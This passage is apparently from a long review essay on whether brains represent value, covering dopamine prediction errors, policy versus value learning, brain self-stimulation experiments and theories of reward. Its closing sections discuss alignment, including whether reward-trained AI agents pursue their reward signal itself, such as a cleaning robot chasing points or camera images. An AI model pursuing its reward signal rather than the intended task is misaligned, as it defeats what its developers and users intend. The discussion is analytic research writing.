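Hayden and Niv add that a system without values can contain signals that look like them. When honeybees need a new home, the possible sites differ in about 20 features, but each scout checks only three or four and signals her assessment to the swarm. The sites then compete for supporters until one wins. The scouts' signals correlate with the overall quality of the sites, although no bee has calculated it. This example only partly supports their case, because each scout still reduces a site to a single rating and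 the ratings still compete. The swarm therefore seems to compare poor estimates of value rather than choose without representing value.

Their last general objection concerns measurement. Researchers can change what people prefer without changing any reward, for example by drawing attention to an item. This should change the activity of a neuron that encodes preference, and not that of one that encodes value. But researchers can measure value only through preferences, so they can't independently tell whether the item's value stayed the same. This is as much a problem for anyone who claims that there are no value neurons as for anyone who claims to have found them.

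### How to learn a policy directly

An agent with a baseline, like the one that chose between the gamble and the certain juice, learns a policy directly. With more than two actions, it needs a leaning $H$ for each, and the softmax rule becomes:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{H(a)}}{\sum_x e^{H(x)}}$$

After action $a$ brings reward $r$, the agent again compares the reward with its baseline $b$, and changes the leanings for that action and for every other action $x$:

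$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha(r-b)\,[1-P(a)]$$

$$H(x) \leftarrow H(x) - \alpha(r-b)\,P(x)$$

Hayden and Niv imagine four actions that bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. Suppose the learning rate is 0.4 and every leaning starts at 0, so the agent takes each action a quarter of the time and the baseline is 2.25 drops. If the agent takes the third action, it gets 0.75 drops more than the baseline. The leaning for that action rises by 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.225, and each of the others falls by 0.075. The chance of taking the third action rises to 31%, and the chance of each of the others falls to 23%.

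The fourth action has become less likely, although it is as good as the third and the agent has not tried it. A learner that stored a separate value for each action would not have changed the fourth action's value. With more training, the agent may come to choose the third action every time, or the fourth, depending on early luck. Hayden and Niv illustrate the end state with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

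The agent still needs a number for $r$. If some actions brought juice and others food, it would have to put both on one scale to compare them with the baseline. Hayden and Niv concede that reinforcement learning assumes a common currency for rewards in this sense, but add that some algorithms only need to judge an outcome against the current alternatives. The utility-scaled dopamine errors that Stauffer and colleagues found could provide a common scale for training.

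### New pairs made from old options

Learners that store values and learners that store policies usually make the same choices, because both come to favour the better option. They should choose differently when an experimenter trains options in pairs and then mixes the pairs. Suppose the options in one pair are rewarded with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and those in another with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2. Training stops when a learner picks the better option of each pair 80% of the time. The experimenter then offers the 0.6 option against the 0.4 option for the first time.

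| What the learner stores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Chance of choosing 0.6 over 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Values relative to the pair's average | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 20% |
| One leaning for each option | +0.69 | −0.69 | +0.69 | −0.69 | 20% |
| A separate policy for each pair | none | none | none | none | 50% |

A learner of absolute values should choose the 0.6 option. A learner that has only a tendency to choose each option, without values, should usually choose the 0.4 option, because it was the better option in its old pair. A learner of relative values should do the same, so a preference for the 0.4 option would rule out absolute values but would not show that the learner has no values.

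Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, ran an experiment of this kind with gains and losses. One pair of options gave people a 75% or 25% chance of winning 50 cents, and another gave a 25% or 75% chance of losing 50 cents. During training with some pairs, people saw the outcomes of both options. In a final test with every combination of options, people chose the option with a 25% chance of losing 50 cents more often than the one with a 25% chance of winning 50 cents, although the first loses 12.5 cents on average and the second earns 12.5 cents.

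Hayden and Niv cite this as evidence for policy learning and say that value learning cannot explain it. Palminteri and colleagues disagree because of another result. In training, people chose the better option about equally often in pairs involving gains and pairs involving losses, so a pure policy learner should have had no preference between the two better options. But in the final test, people clearly favoured the one that won money.

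Values that are partly relative can explain both results. The average value of the gain pair is +25 cents and that of the loss pair is −25 cents. If people subtract two thirds of the average from each option, the two gain options are worth about 21 and −4 cents, and the two loss options about 4 and −21 cents. The option with the smaller risk of losing is then worth more than the one with the smaller chance of winning, but the best gain option is still worth the most. The model fitted by Palminteri and colleagues gave a value of −4.8 cents to the smaller chance of winning and +4.9 cents to the smaller risk of losing.

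Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham went on to make people prefer an option that paid off less often, without using losses. In the third experiment of *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, 21 people learned one pair of options with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 and another with 0.8 and 0.7. When the 0.6 and 0.8 options first appeared together, people tended to choose the 0.6 option (p = 0.0035). The 0.6 option had been much better than its old partner, while the 0.8 option had been only slightly better. In the two earlier experiments, people were indifferent between options with reward probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, each of which had a reward probability 0.2 higher than its partner's.

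The researchers concluded that their data "appear incompatible with policy learning", since someone facing a new pair would have to learn a new policy and should start by guessing. That argument counts against a separate policy for each pair, but not against a general tendency to choose each option, which could carry over to new pairs. Such a tendency would also grow faster for the 0.6 option, because it had a larger advantage over its partner. However, the researchers also fitted an actor–critic model, which learns tendencies to choose actions, and it predicted the first choices poorly. How often people had chosen an option in training also did not reliably predict whether they would prefer it later. The evidence therefore favours relative values over policies, though less decisively than the researchers' conclusion suggests.

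Neither reading supports the view of Hayden and Niv's opponents that each item has a fixed value. But these experiments showed people the outcome of the option they had rejected, which encourages them to compare the two options. In Palminteri and colleagues' study, the reversal did not appear when people saw only the outcome of their own choice, which is all a monkey sees in a juice task.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

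If animals learn policies directly, dopamine might do something other than signal an error in value. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman studied how mice learn to collect sweetened water that arrives a second after a tone ends. The water came whatever the mice did, but they got it sooner if they were already licking. In the policy model of *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, the error depends on whether the mouse collected the water faster or slower than expected, and dopamine sets the learning rate rather than carrying this error.

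To separate the two roles, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons when water arrived. One group of mice received stimulation only on trials when they had licked in advance, and another only on trials when they had not. A mouse that licks in advance expects to be quick, so in the model its errors are mostly negative, whereas one that doesn't lick in advance expects to be slow, so its errors are mostly positive.

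Suppose the average error after advance licking is −0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, so the tendency to lick changes by −0.02. If stimulation doubles the learning rate, the change becomes −0.04, and the mouse should learn to lick less. If stimulation instead adds 0.5 to the error, the change is 0.1 × (−0.2 + 0.5) = +0.03, and the mouse should lick more.

The five mice that received stimulation after licking later licked less before the water came, and the six that received it after not licking later licked more. This would be surprising if dopamine simply reinforced whatever the animal had just done. The groups were small, but data from nine mice trained without stimulation were consistent with this result. Those with the largest dopamine responses to the first rewards later prepared least for the water.

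The stimulation in that test only about doubled the natural response to the reward. When the researchers gave four other mice much stronger and longer stimulation after licking, the mice licked more. To reproduce this in their model, the researchers had to let large bursts change the error as well as the learning rate. Many earlier experiments may therefore have produced an error signal that natural rewards do not. Chang and colleagues' inhibition of dopamine neurons at a reward is harder to explain on this account, because a lower learning rate should have made the animals learn less, not learn the opposite.

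*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) reports that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come ten times less often, mice learn ten times as much from each one. This rule could apply whether animals are learning values or policies.

Coddington and colleagues' result makes it more plausible that animals learn some behaviour directly as a policy, but not that they choose between goods that way.

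### Learning by repetition

Animals could also learn from their own actions without any evaluation. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig described "habits without values", in which an action grows stronger each time the animal performs it, whatever follows. Such learning needs an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it:

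$$\delta_A = A - P$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the animal takes the action and 0 if it does not, and $P$ is the strength of the prediction. The animal then adds $\alpha\,\delta_A$, the learning rate times the error, to $P$. This rule has no term for reward. If a sound predicts a left turn with a strength of 0.5 and the mouse turns left, the error is +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the strength rises to 0.55, and the same turn next time produces an error of +0.45.

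*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports such a signal in the tail (rear) of the striatum. Mice heard a mixture of tones and went left or right for a reward, depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording. This response shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in speed and turning angle did not explain the decline. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement again produced a larger response. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change the dopamine response.

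The researchers excluded eight mice that showed reward responses, which earlier studies had not found in the tail of the striatum. A neighbouring part of the striatum does respond to reward, so misplaced fibres are a reasonable explanation for these responses. Excluding the mice still weakens the evidence that the tail does not respond to reward, but not the evidence about practice and unfamiliar sounds. Dopamine in the tail also responds to threats such as a puff of air, so it cannot carry only action prediction errors.

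Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum during the choice gradually biased mice towards the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere over a session, but did not affect the choice on the stimulated trial. In a simpler task where mice could choose either port, stimulating the tail produced no preference, whereas stimulating the ventral striatum did. These results are good evidence that dopamine in the tail strengthens the link between a sound and an action without making the action more rewarding.

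Repetition alone cannot teach a mouse which action is right. If a mouse turns left half the time after a sound, and its habit of turning left has a strength of 0.5, errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel and the strength doesn't change. Once reward learning has raised the share of left turns to 80%, the average error is 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3, and the strength climbs towards 0.8. In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, the habit system therefore copies what the reward system has learned and later takes over. Their results in mice fit this sequence, since inhibiting neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training but increasingly biased choices once the mice were right about 65% of the time.

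A well-trained mouse may thus choose without consulting any value, as Hayden and Niv propose, but only because it learned from reward earlier. Dopamine's teaching role also seems to extend beyond value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues, before the cues had any connection with reward.

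### How far the defenders' replies go

Hayden and Niv suspect that many supposed value neurons encode a preference for one option over another, as Tremblay and Schultz's recordings seemed to suggest. Menu invariance is good evidence against this, because a neuron that encoded a relative preference should respond differently to the same juice when the alternative changes.

But menu invariance also fits another of Hayden and Niv's explanations, that the neurons encode the identity of an outcome. If a neuron fired for each drop of apple juice, its firing wouldn't depend on the alternative either. Chosen value cells are harder to explain this way, because there is no reason to expect a code for identity to match the rate at which the monkey trades one juice for another.

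Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test based on addition. If neurons encode value, two offers of 0.05 ml of juice presented together should produce the same activity as one offer of 0.1 ml, even if the monkey has never seen that combination. They knew of no experiment that had run this test. The bundle experiments from Schultz's laboratory come close, but they do not show how the brain would value a combination that was new to the animal.

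New combinations are also a problem for the view that animals store responses instead of values. Twenty goods in five amounts each make 100 possible offers and 4,750 possible choices between different goods. No animal could learn a separate response to every pair, but 100 values would cover them all. Storing a leaning for each of the 100 offers would work too. In the transfer experiments, people applied what they had learned in one pair to another and made mistakes that a fixed scale of value would not produce.

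Gardner's results in rats give the defenders of value representation better support on this point, because the rats' exchange rates were transitive, and preferences learned separately for each pair need not be. But the rats struggled with new pairings at first, which may mean that they calculated values only when a pairing required it, a possibility Hayden and Niv allow.

Stimulation most directly addresses the objection that neural activity only correlates with value. Ballesta and colleagues found that electrical current in the orbitofrontal cortex biased choices toward the juice with the wider range of values, which attention, arousal or a planned movement would not obviously explain. This is strong evidence that something in the orbitofrontal cortex that varies with the worth of each good helps determine choice. However, it does not separate value from strength of preference in Hayden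 and Niv's sense, because a current that strengthened the preference for each juice in proportion to its range would have the same effect.

The evidence also comes from monkeys with long practice at trading one juice against another, a task that favors careful comparison. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose values they have experienced directly. Another area might store values for those choices, or the animals might use a policy. Researchers could test this by artificially adding value to one option, as Ballesta and colleagues did, while an animal makes an easy, familiar choice rather than a close one.

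## Is reward itself what animals pursue?

Reward can train a mouse to turn left out of habit, and the mouse may not consult any value when it turns. This doesn't settle whether the mouse turns left in order to get reward. In reinforcement learning, an ideal agent maximises the reward it can expect, which suggests that the mouse does. In an animal, though, "reward" could mean at least three things. A thirsty monkey that reaches for juice might be pursuing the signal that juice produces in its brain, the juice itself, or a goal it has learned to care about. Learned goals are easiest to see in people, who may spend years on a proof that brings them neither food nor money.

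These candidates usually occur together. To separate them, researchers have delivered a signal without any food or drink, and have changed how much an animal values a food without letting it learn anything new about the cues that predict the food.

If animals pursue an internal signal, the dopamine prediction error is a poor candidate. Under the temporal-difference rule, errors average zero once the values are accurate, whether a monkey gets juice on every trial or gets nothing. A monkey that pursued errors would therefore have no lasting reason to prefer the juice. A more likely candidate is a signal that plays the role of $r$, the reward from which the brain computes the error.

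### Working for stimulation alone

James Olds and Peter Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*, reported that rats would work when the only reward was a pulse of current in the brain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999), Olds got the idea from a rat that kept returning to the place in an open enclosure where he had last given it a brief current.

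Olds and Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. In the test described in NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes, and the researchers recorded how much of each period the rats spent pressing. With electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, rats pressed often and for long periods. At other sites the current had no effect on pressing, and at some the rats did everything they could to avoid it. Because the effect depended on the site, the current did not simply make the animals restless.

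Olds later called the discovery a minor revolution for the theory that reward is relief from a need, because animals worked to turn on brain stimulation as well as to turn off discomfort. *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats even prefer stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract between the midbrain and forebrain, to food and water. If food matters to a rat only because of the signal it causes, a stronger and quicker source of that signal should displace food, as stimulation did here.

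But it is not clear which signal the current imitates. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* explains that the current seems to directly excite fast fibres that run down towards the midbrain, whereas dopamine fibres are slow and run upwards. One proposal is that the fast fibres in turn excite the dopamine neurons. If so, the current might supply something like $r$, to which the dopamine neurons respond.

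A rat could also press more and more without expecting anything. If each press produces a positive error, an agent that stores only a tendency to press will strengthen that tendency without needing to represent the stimulation as something to obtain.

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*, tested whether rats mentally represent the stimulation of their dopamine neurons. The rats learned that one sound predicted a sugar pellet and another predicted one second of light that stimulated these neurons. Separately, they learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. In the final test, the researchers played the sounds with both levers present, but neither lever produced anything. Rats that expected stimulation after its sound, and knew which lever had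 produced it, should press that lever when they heard the sound. Rats that had only acquired a stronger tendency to press would have no reason to favour it, because the sound and the lever had never occurred together.

Five rats received 50 light pulses a second (50 Hz). The stimulation sound made them press the stimulation lever, just as the food sound made them press the food lever, so they treated stimulation as a specific event they could expect and work for. Six other rats received 20 Hz, close to the rate at which dopamine neurons fire when something unexpectedly good happens. The stimulation sound did not make these rats press either lever more. They had worked for stimulation when every press produced it, but lost interest when it took an average of five or ten presses. They kept working for pellets that required the same number of presses.

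In a blocking experiment with nine rats, the 20 Hz stimulation still made the rats learn about a sound they would normally have ignored. The effect was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.047), but it appeared again in the rats from the first experiment. Rats that learned more from 20 Hz stimulation also tended to press more for 50 Hz stimulation later, so the two effects probably do not come from separate groups of neurons. Millard and colleagues concluded that a natural prediction error drives learning without being a reward, and that people and animals have no everyday experience like the 50 Hz stimulation.

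This conclusion goes further than the results. A small reward can be worth one press but not ten, so the rats' behaviour suggests that 20 Hz stimulation was worth little to them rather than nothing. It is also unclear which frequency better imitates food. Both produced about the same number of impulses, but at 50 Hz the impulses came closer together and released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In the three rats tested, a pellet released more dopamine than 20 Hz stimulation did. The release from a pellet lasted longer than that from 50 Hz stimulation, but its peak was not detectably different. If dopamine release matters more than firing, 50 Hz may be the better imitation of food.

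Animals can pursue an internal signal when an experimenter lets them trigger it, but this doesn't show that they pursue the same signal when they look for food. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* found that mice pressed for 50 Hz stimulation of dopamine neurons just as readily when they were sated. Hunger changes how hard an animal works for food, so food's value to the animal must depend on something that this stimulation bypasses.

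### A change in worth without new learning

Millard and colleagues also ran a devaluation test on the rats from their blocking experiment. In a different place, they let the rats eat the food that the newly learned sound predicted. They injected half the rats immediately afterwards with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, and the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to associate the illness with the food. When the researchers played the sound again without food, the rats injected immediately spent less time at the food port than the others (p = 0.029).

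A stored value cannot explain this, because the rats had not heard the sound since becoming ill. They must have learned which food the sound predicted. Without the stimulation they would have learned little about the sound, so the stimulation must have taught them this link.

Devaluation makes animals do less, which might reflect a general effect such as sickness or sluggishness. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) raised an outcome's value instead. When one metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, a tube squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite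 wall.

The researchers then gave the rats drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the levers appeared without any squirts. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled the salt lever within seconds of its first appearance. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. When their sodium levels had recovered several days later, their attraction to the salt lever largely disappeared.

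The rats had always found this solution disgusting, so no average of their past experience with it could have been positive. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) argues that a purely stored value would have stayed negative until the rats tasted the salt in their new state. A stored tendency to avoid the lever would also have persisted.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains the change by letting the state of the body alter a cue's learned value at the moment the animal meets the cue. Robinson and Berridge use an additive version. For a cue followed directly by its outcome, it amounts to

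$$\tilde V = r + \log \kappa$$

where $r$ is the learned value and $\kappa$ represents the current state. If the salt lever's learned value is −2 and $\kappa$ is 1, the lever is worth −2. If $\kappa$ rises to 50, it is worth about +1.9. Multiplying by $\kappa$ would not work, because a negative value would only become more negative.

However, $\kappa$ cannot apply equally to every cue. The third lever had a value of about 0, so the same increase would have raised its value to 3.9 and made it more attractive than the salt lever. The change must depend on a memory that the salt lever leads to saltiness, as Robinson and Berridge recognise.

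That memory could be simpler than a full map of the task. In the *Reward Bases* model, an animal learns a separate prediction for each type of reward and weights it by how much the animal currently needs that reward. Suppose the salt lever predicts one unit of salt, and salt has a weight of −2 in a healthy rat and +2 in a deprived one. When the rat becomes deprived, the lever's value changes immediately from −2 to +2, while the other two levers keep their values. The rats had no experience from which to learn the new weight, so it must come from the way the body regulates sodium.

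*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes models in which reward depends on how far an outcome moves the body toward or away from balance. If a rat is 3 units short of sodium and a squirt of sodium solution supplies 2, the shortage falls to 1 and the reward is +2. The same squirt moves a rat whose sodium is already balanced 2 units away from balance, so the reward is −2.

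It is less clear that the rats were trying to get salt. The lever was not salty, and nibbling it had never produced salt. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats did not work for salt until they had tasted it while deprived, but also a study in which rats pressed a lever associated with salt more often as soon as they were deprived. Attraction to a cue may therefore change more easily than the choice of an action for its outcome, but the evidence on actions is mixed.

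The role of dopamine is also unclear. When Robinson and Berridge presented the salt lever to other deprived rats, they found more neural activity in the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons responded differently to salt when animals needed sodium. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not affect the animals' appetite for salt. That experiment measured appetite for salt itself, so dopamine might still be necessary for attraction to a cue.

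### Dopamine after a meal

In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) tested whether dopamine signals can change as quickly as behaviour. They trained rats for 10 to 15 days with a five-second tone followed by a food pellet. In the test, 14 hungry rats heard the tone three times without food, then again three times after a 30-minute break. During the break they had unlimited pellets, their ordinary chow or no food, each on a different day.

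Dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens was lower after either meal than after no food. After pellets, the difference appeared on the first tone, before the rats could learn that the tone now predicted something they wanted less. After chow, it was not clear until the second tone. In a separate test, both meals made rats press a lever less for pellets, but those rats were still earning pellets and could have learned from them.

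If the rats had based the tone's value on the specific food it predicted, filling up on pellets should have had a larger effect than filling up on chow. Overall the effects were similar, so general hunger might scale a stored value up or down. If the tone's stored value is 2 and a meal halves the scale, the dopamine response immediately falls to the level for a value of 1, and the rat doesn't need to remember which food is coming. Scaling can explain the effects of the meals but not the salt experiment, where the value of only one lever changed sign.

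The pellets themselves triggered as much dopamine release after a meal as before it. When the researchers paired the tone with pellets again, the response to the tone returned to its earlier level after only two pairings. Robke and colleagues suggest that the undiminished response to the pellet quickly retrained the response to the tone. That would require very fast learning, since a learning rate of 0.1 would close only 19% of the gap in two pairings. The pellets might instead have signaled to the rats that the part of the session with food had begun. The response to the tone also tended to rise in rats that had not eaten (p = 0.08), which fits this explanation.

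The lasting response to pellets conflicts with an earlier study from the same laboratory, in which a meal immediately reduced the dopamine released in response to a pellet. In that study the rats ate before the session, so the first pellet may also have signalled how much they would enjoy the whole session. Until someone tests this explanation, it is uncertain whether dopamine responses to food itself adjust to satiety.

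Together with the salt experiment, these results show that a stored average of past reward does not alone determine what an animal pursues. They do not settle whether the animal pursues the outcome or the internal signal that the outcome produces. A food that an animal no longer needs may produce a weaker signal, so an animal that wanted only the signal should lose interest in that food too. But it would have to know which food is coming to know that the signal will be weaker.

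### Innate signals or acquired goals

In his talk *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026), a philosopher at the University of Michigan, said that whatever plays the role of reward in a mind must both supply signals simple enough to be innate, which update the mind's values, and be what the mind tries to achieve. In standard reinforcement learning one number fills both roles, although some researchers deny that trained artificial agents pursue it.

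Nativism is the view that reward consists of innate signals from things such as calorie-rich food, sex and bodily harm, and that everything else, such as a $20 bill, gets its value by predicting those signals. This view fits temporal-difference learning well, and it is consistent with the salt experiment if the innate signal depends on the body's needs.

His main objection is that nativism makes the signal the goal. The best possible life would then be spent pressing a button that produces the signal, as Olds and Milner's rats did. People regard compulsive behaviour like this, such as endlessly scrolling through bad news, as a disorder, and can resist it on reflection. He adds that under nativism, science and love are only means to such signals.

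A nativist could reply that people who resist the habit expect it to leave them with less reward in the long run. An animal that has never pressed the button also has no reason to look for it, whatever it is pursuing. So resistance is weaker evidence against nativism than de Font-Reaulx suggests. It would be much harder for a nativist to explain someone who gave up the button while certain that it would bring more of the signal over a lifetime.

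On the goal-based view, reward is the achievement of things a person has come to want for their own sake. De Font-Reaulx attributes this view to 2019 work by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield. For a mathematician, proving Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) would itself be the reward, even if it never led to food or money. The view explains why people pursue such goals and connects reinforcement learning to how people ordinarily talk about wanting.

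The objection is about where the goals come from. If people learn their goals, and learning requires a target, they must have had a target before they had any goals. Innate goals such as staying fed could stop this regress, but the view would then have to explain how hunger leads to an interest in prime numbers that no longer depends on food. De Font-Reaulx also points out that calories and mathematical proofs play very different roles in the mind, which makes it odd to treat both as the same kind of reward.

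### Desire and the teaching signal

In the theory Timothy Schroeder sets out in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), to desire something for its own sake is to represent it as a reward, which means that representing it as having happened tends to produce the brain's reward-learning signal. A thirsty monkey therefore desires juice because tasting juice produces that signal. The signal makes juice the object of the monkey's desire, but the monkey doesn't desire the signal itself. The theory also allows that a rat desires salt as soon as it becomes salt-deprived, even if it has yet to taste it, because tasting salt would now produce a positive signal.

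Hartner (2014), in *From desire to subjective value*, objects to the wider project of looking for beliefs and desires in neuroscience. He argues that neuroeconomists explain choice in terms of subjective value without mentioning desires, and that their explanation seems unlikely to translate into one about desires. He concludes that philosophers should let the science develop its own concepts instead of using its data to defend theories built on everyday ones. But Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain usually computes subjective value at all, so it would be premature to replace "desire" with it.

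Experiments on dopamine raise a more specific difficulty for Schroeder's theory. Costa and colleagues found that dopamine tracks errors in predicting neutral cues, and Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine responses in the tail of the striatum that reinforce actions regardless of reward. If producing any dopamine teaching signal were enough for something to be desired, a rat would desire neutral sounds and a mouse would desire its own habitual turns. The theory therefore has to pick out the signals that concern reward without defining them as the ones produced by things the animal desires, which would be circular.

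### Reward signals as evidence

Under De Font-Reaulx's own proposal, evidentialism, reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*, and the mind tries to obtain basic value rather than the signals. He compares this with vision. A person uses light on the retina to estimate how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree, not the light.

Bayes' rule shows how this would work. Suppose a monkey thinks there is an even chance that a new fruit is good. A good fruit produces a reward signal 90% of the time and a worthless one 20% of the time. If the monkey tastes the fruit and the signal occurs, the probability that it is good becomes

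$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.82$$

If the monkey knows that an electrode will produce the signal whatever it eats, the signal is equally likely for a good fruit and a worthless one, so the probability that the fruit is good stays at 0.5. This is why de Font-Reaulx thinks a rational creature would not spend its life pressing the button. It would treat the signal as people treat an optical illusion once they know how it works. Evidence about value could also reach the mind without a reward signal, as when someone who wants a doughnut reads that it contains 600 calories and wants it less.

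The mind would not have to carry out these calculations. De Font-Reaulx shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning can also arrive at the right values if the reward signal equals basic value on average. If the signal is systematically wrong, the learner never learns the right values. His example is a creature whose basic value lies in healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar.

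That example also shows the proposal's main weakness. If every signal the creature receives favours sugar, something else has to make healthy eating its real target. De Font-Reaulx replies that basic value is whatever quantity regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and that nothing in the world has to correspond to it. He imagines a man who pursues holiness, and argues that we could explain the man's behaviour even if nothing were holy. But if nothing fixes the true basic value of sugar, it is hard to see what would make the sugar signal misleading, or what value the learner's estimates should approach.

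The animal experiments do not clearly favour evidentialism either. Stauffer and colleagues' monkeys came to prefer pictures that led to artificial stimulation. An evidentialist can explain this preference, because the monkeys could not have known where the signal came from. But people who take addictive drugs often do know where the signal comes from, and many still want the drug. De Font-Reaulx could answer that reward signals act before reflection, so this knowledge does not always reach the system that learns from them. To make that answer testable, he would need to say in advance when the knowledge should weaken the desire.

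## What follows for artificial agents trained with reward?

The designers of an artificial agent write the rule that produces its reward signal, but they can't tell from that rule what the trained agent will pursue. A cleaning robot that earns a point whenever its camera shows a clean floor might pursue clean floors, camera images of clean floors or the points themselves. It might also repeat movements that used to earn points. What a trained agent will pursue is a central question in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and writers on alignment have drawn on research about dopamine and value neurons to answer it.

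### How the neuroscience entered writing on alignment

In 2011, a long survey of human motivation brought much of this research to readers interested in alignment. According to the survey, neurons that encode value in their firing rates produce human choices. The brain, it said, gives each option a value and chooses the one with the strongest signal.

Much of the survey has held up, including the link between dopamine and prediction errors. But its claim about choice rested mostly on recordings from monkeys that were about to move their eyes or arms. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein later showed how easily researchers can confuse an action's value with a tendency to choose it when they interpret such recordings. Electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys has since shifted their choices as a value account predicts, but silencing that area in rats left familiar choices unchanged.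 Value-coding neurons therefore seem to help produce some choices, which is less than the survey claimed.

The survey also measured utility in spikes per second, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Range adaptation undermines that scale, because the same firing rate corresponds to different amounts of juice in different sessions.

Palminteri and colleagues, and later Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, found conditions in which people choosing between options from different pairs make the mistakes that purely relative values would cause. This weakens a further claim, that the brain must store values in some absolute form because people seldom make such mistakes.

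*Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an article for readers in both AI and neuroscience, used the dopamine findings to sketch how most of the brain learns. It likened dopamine's effect in the cortex to training a policy and in the striatum to training a value estimate. It also suggested that no part of the brain does temporal-difference learning. In January 2023, the author added a warning that the article contains important errors, mostly about how the brain's anatomy implements the scheme. The preprint from Uchida's laboratory gives another reason to doubt the article, because it describes a circuit that could compute the temporal-difference error.

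### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that many researchers misunderstand what reward does to an agent. In his view, reward changes the agent rather than measuring how good an outcome is. He predicted that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal above everything else.

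Turner tests whether an agent pursues reward by asking what it would choose if it could either get reward or complete the task, but not both. An agent that pursues reward would reliably choose the reward. Similarly, a person who pursues reward would choose the brain's reward signal over pizza if they could have only one.

His prediction rests on how reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. When someone eats pizza, for example, the reward strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them. Likewise, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button changes its behaviour, but knowing this gives it no reason to press the button itself.

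The opening section's agent with a baseline illustrates his claim about what reward is. When 4 drops of juice arrived after a gamble, the agent's leaning towards gambling rose by 0.1. If training stops there, this change is all that remains of the reward, and the agent has no record that 4 drops were good. Trainers can also reward steps that have no worth in themselves. For example, they might give a robot points for moving towards rubbish so that it learns more quickly to pick rubbish up.

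Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly pursue it. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a point only when it reaches a red bin, training favours robots that pursue red things as much as those that pursue points.

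This reply shows that selection alone does not produce reward-seeking, but it gives no reason to think reward-seeking unlikely. If the two robots score equally in training, the result depends on which pursuit the network learns more easily. Turner noted that training on many different tasks could favour reward-seeking, because thoughts about reward could help with all of them, while thoughts about rubbish help only with cleaning. He added that an agent pursuing the rewarded activities themselves would still earn just as much reward.

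Mathematical proofs that some learning methods find the reward-maximising policy do not settle the matter either, because they generally assume that the agent learns about every option, however remote or dangerous. Turner points out that a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself, and that people can avoid becoming addicted to a drug by never taking it.

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods, which include REINFORCE and a widely used successor, PPO, adjust a policy directly from the rewards it earns, without learning a model of what actions lead to. He had already acknowledged in the original text that the choice of algorithm might affect his prediction and that he had not analysed agents built from pretrained language models. He also accepted that some people care strongly about reward itself.

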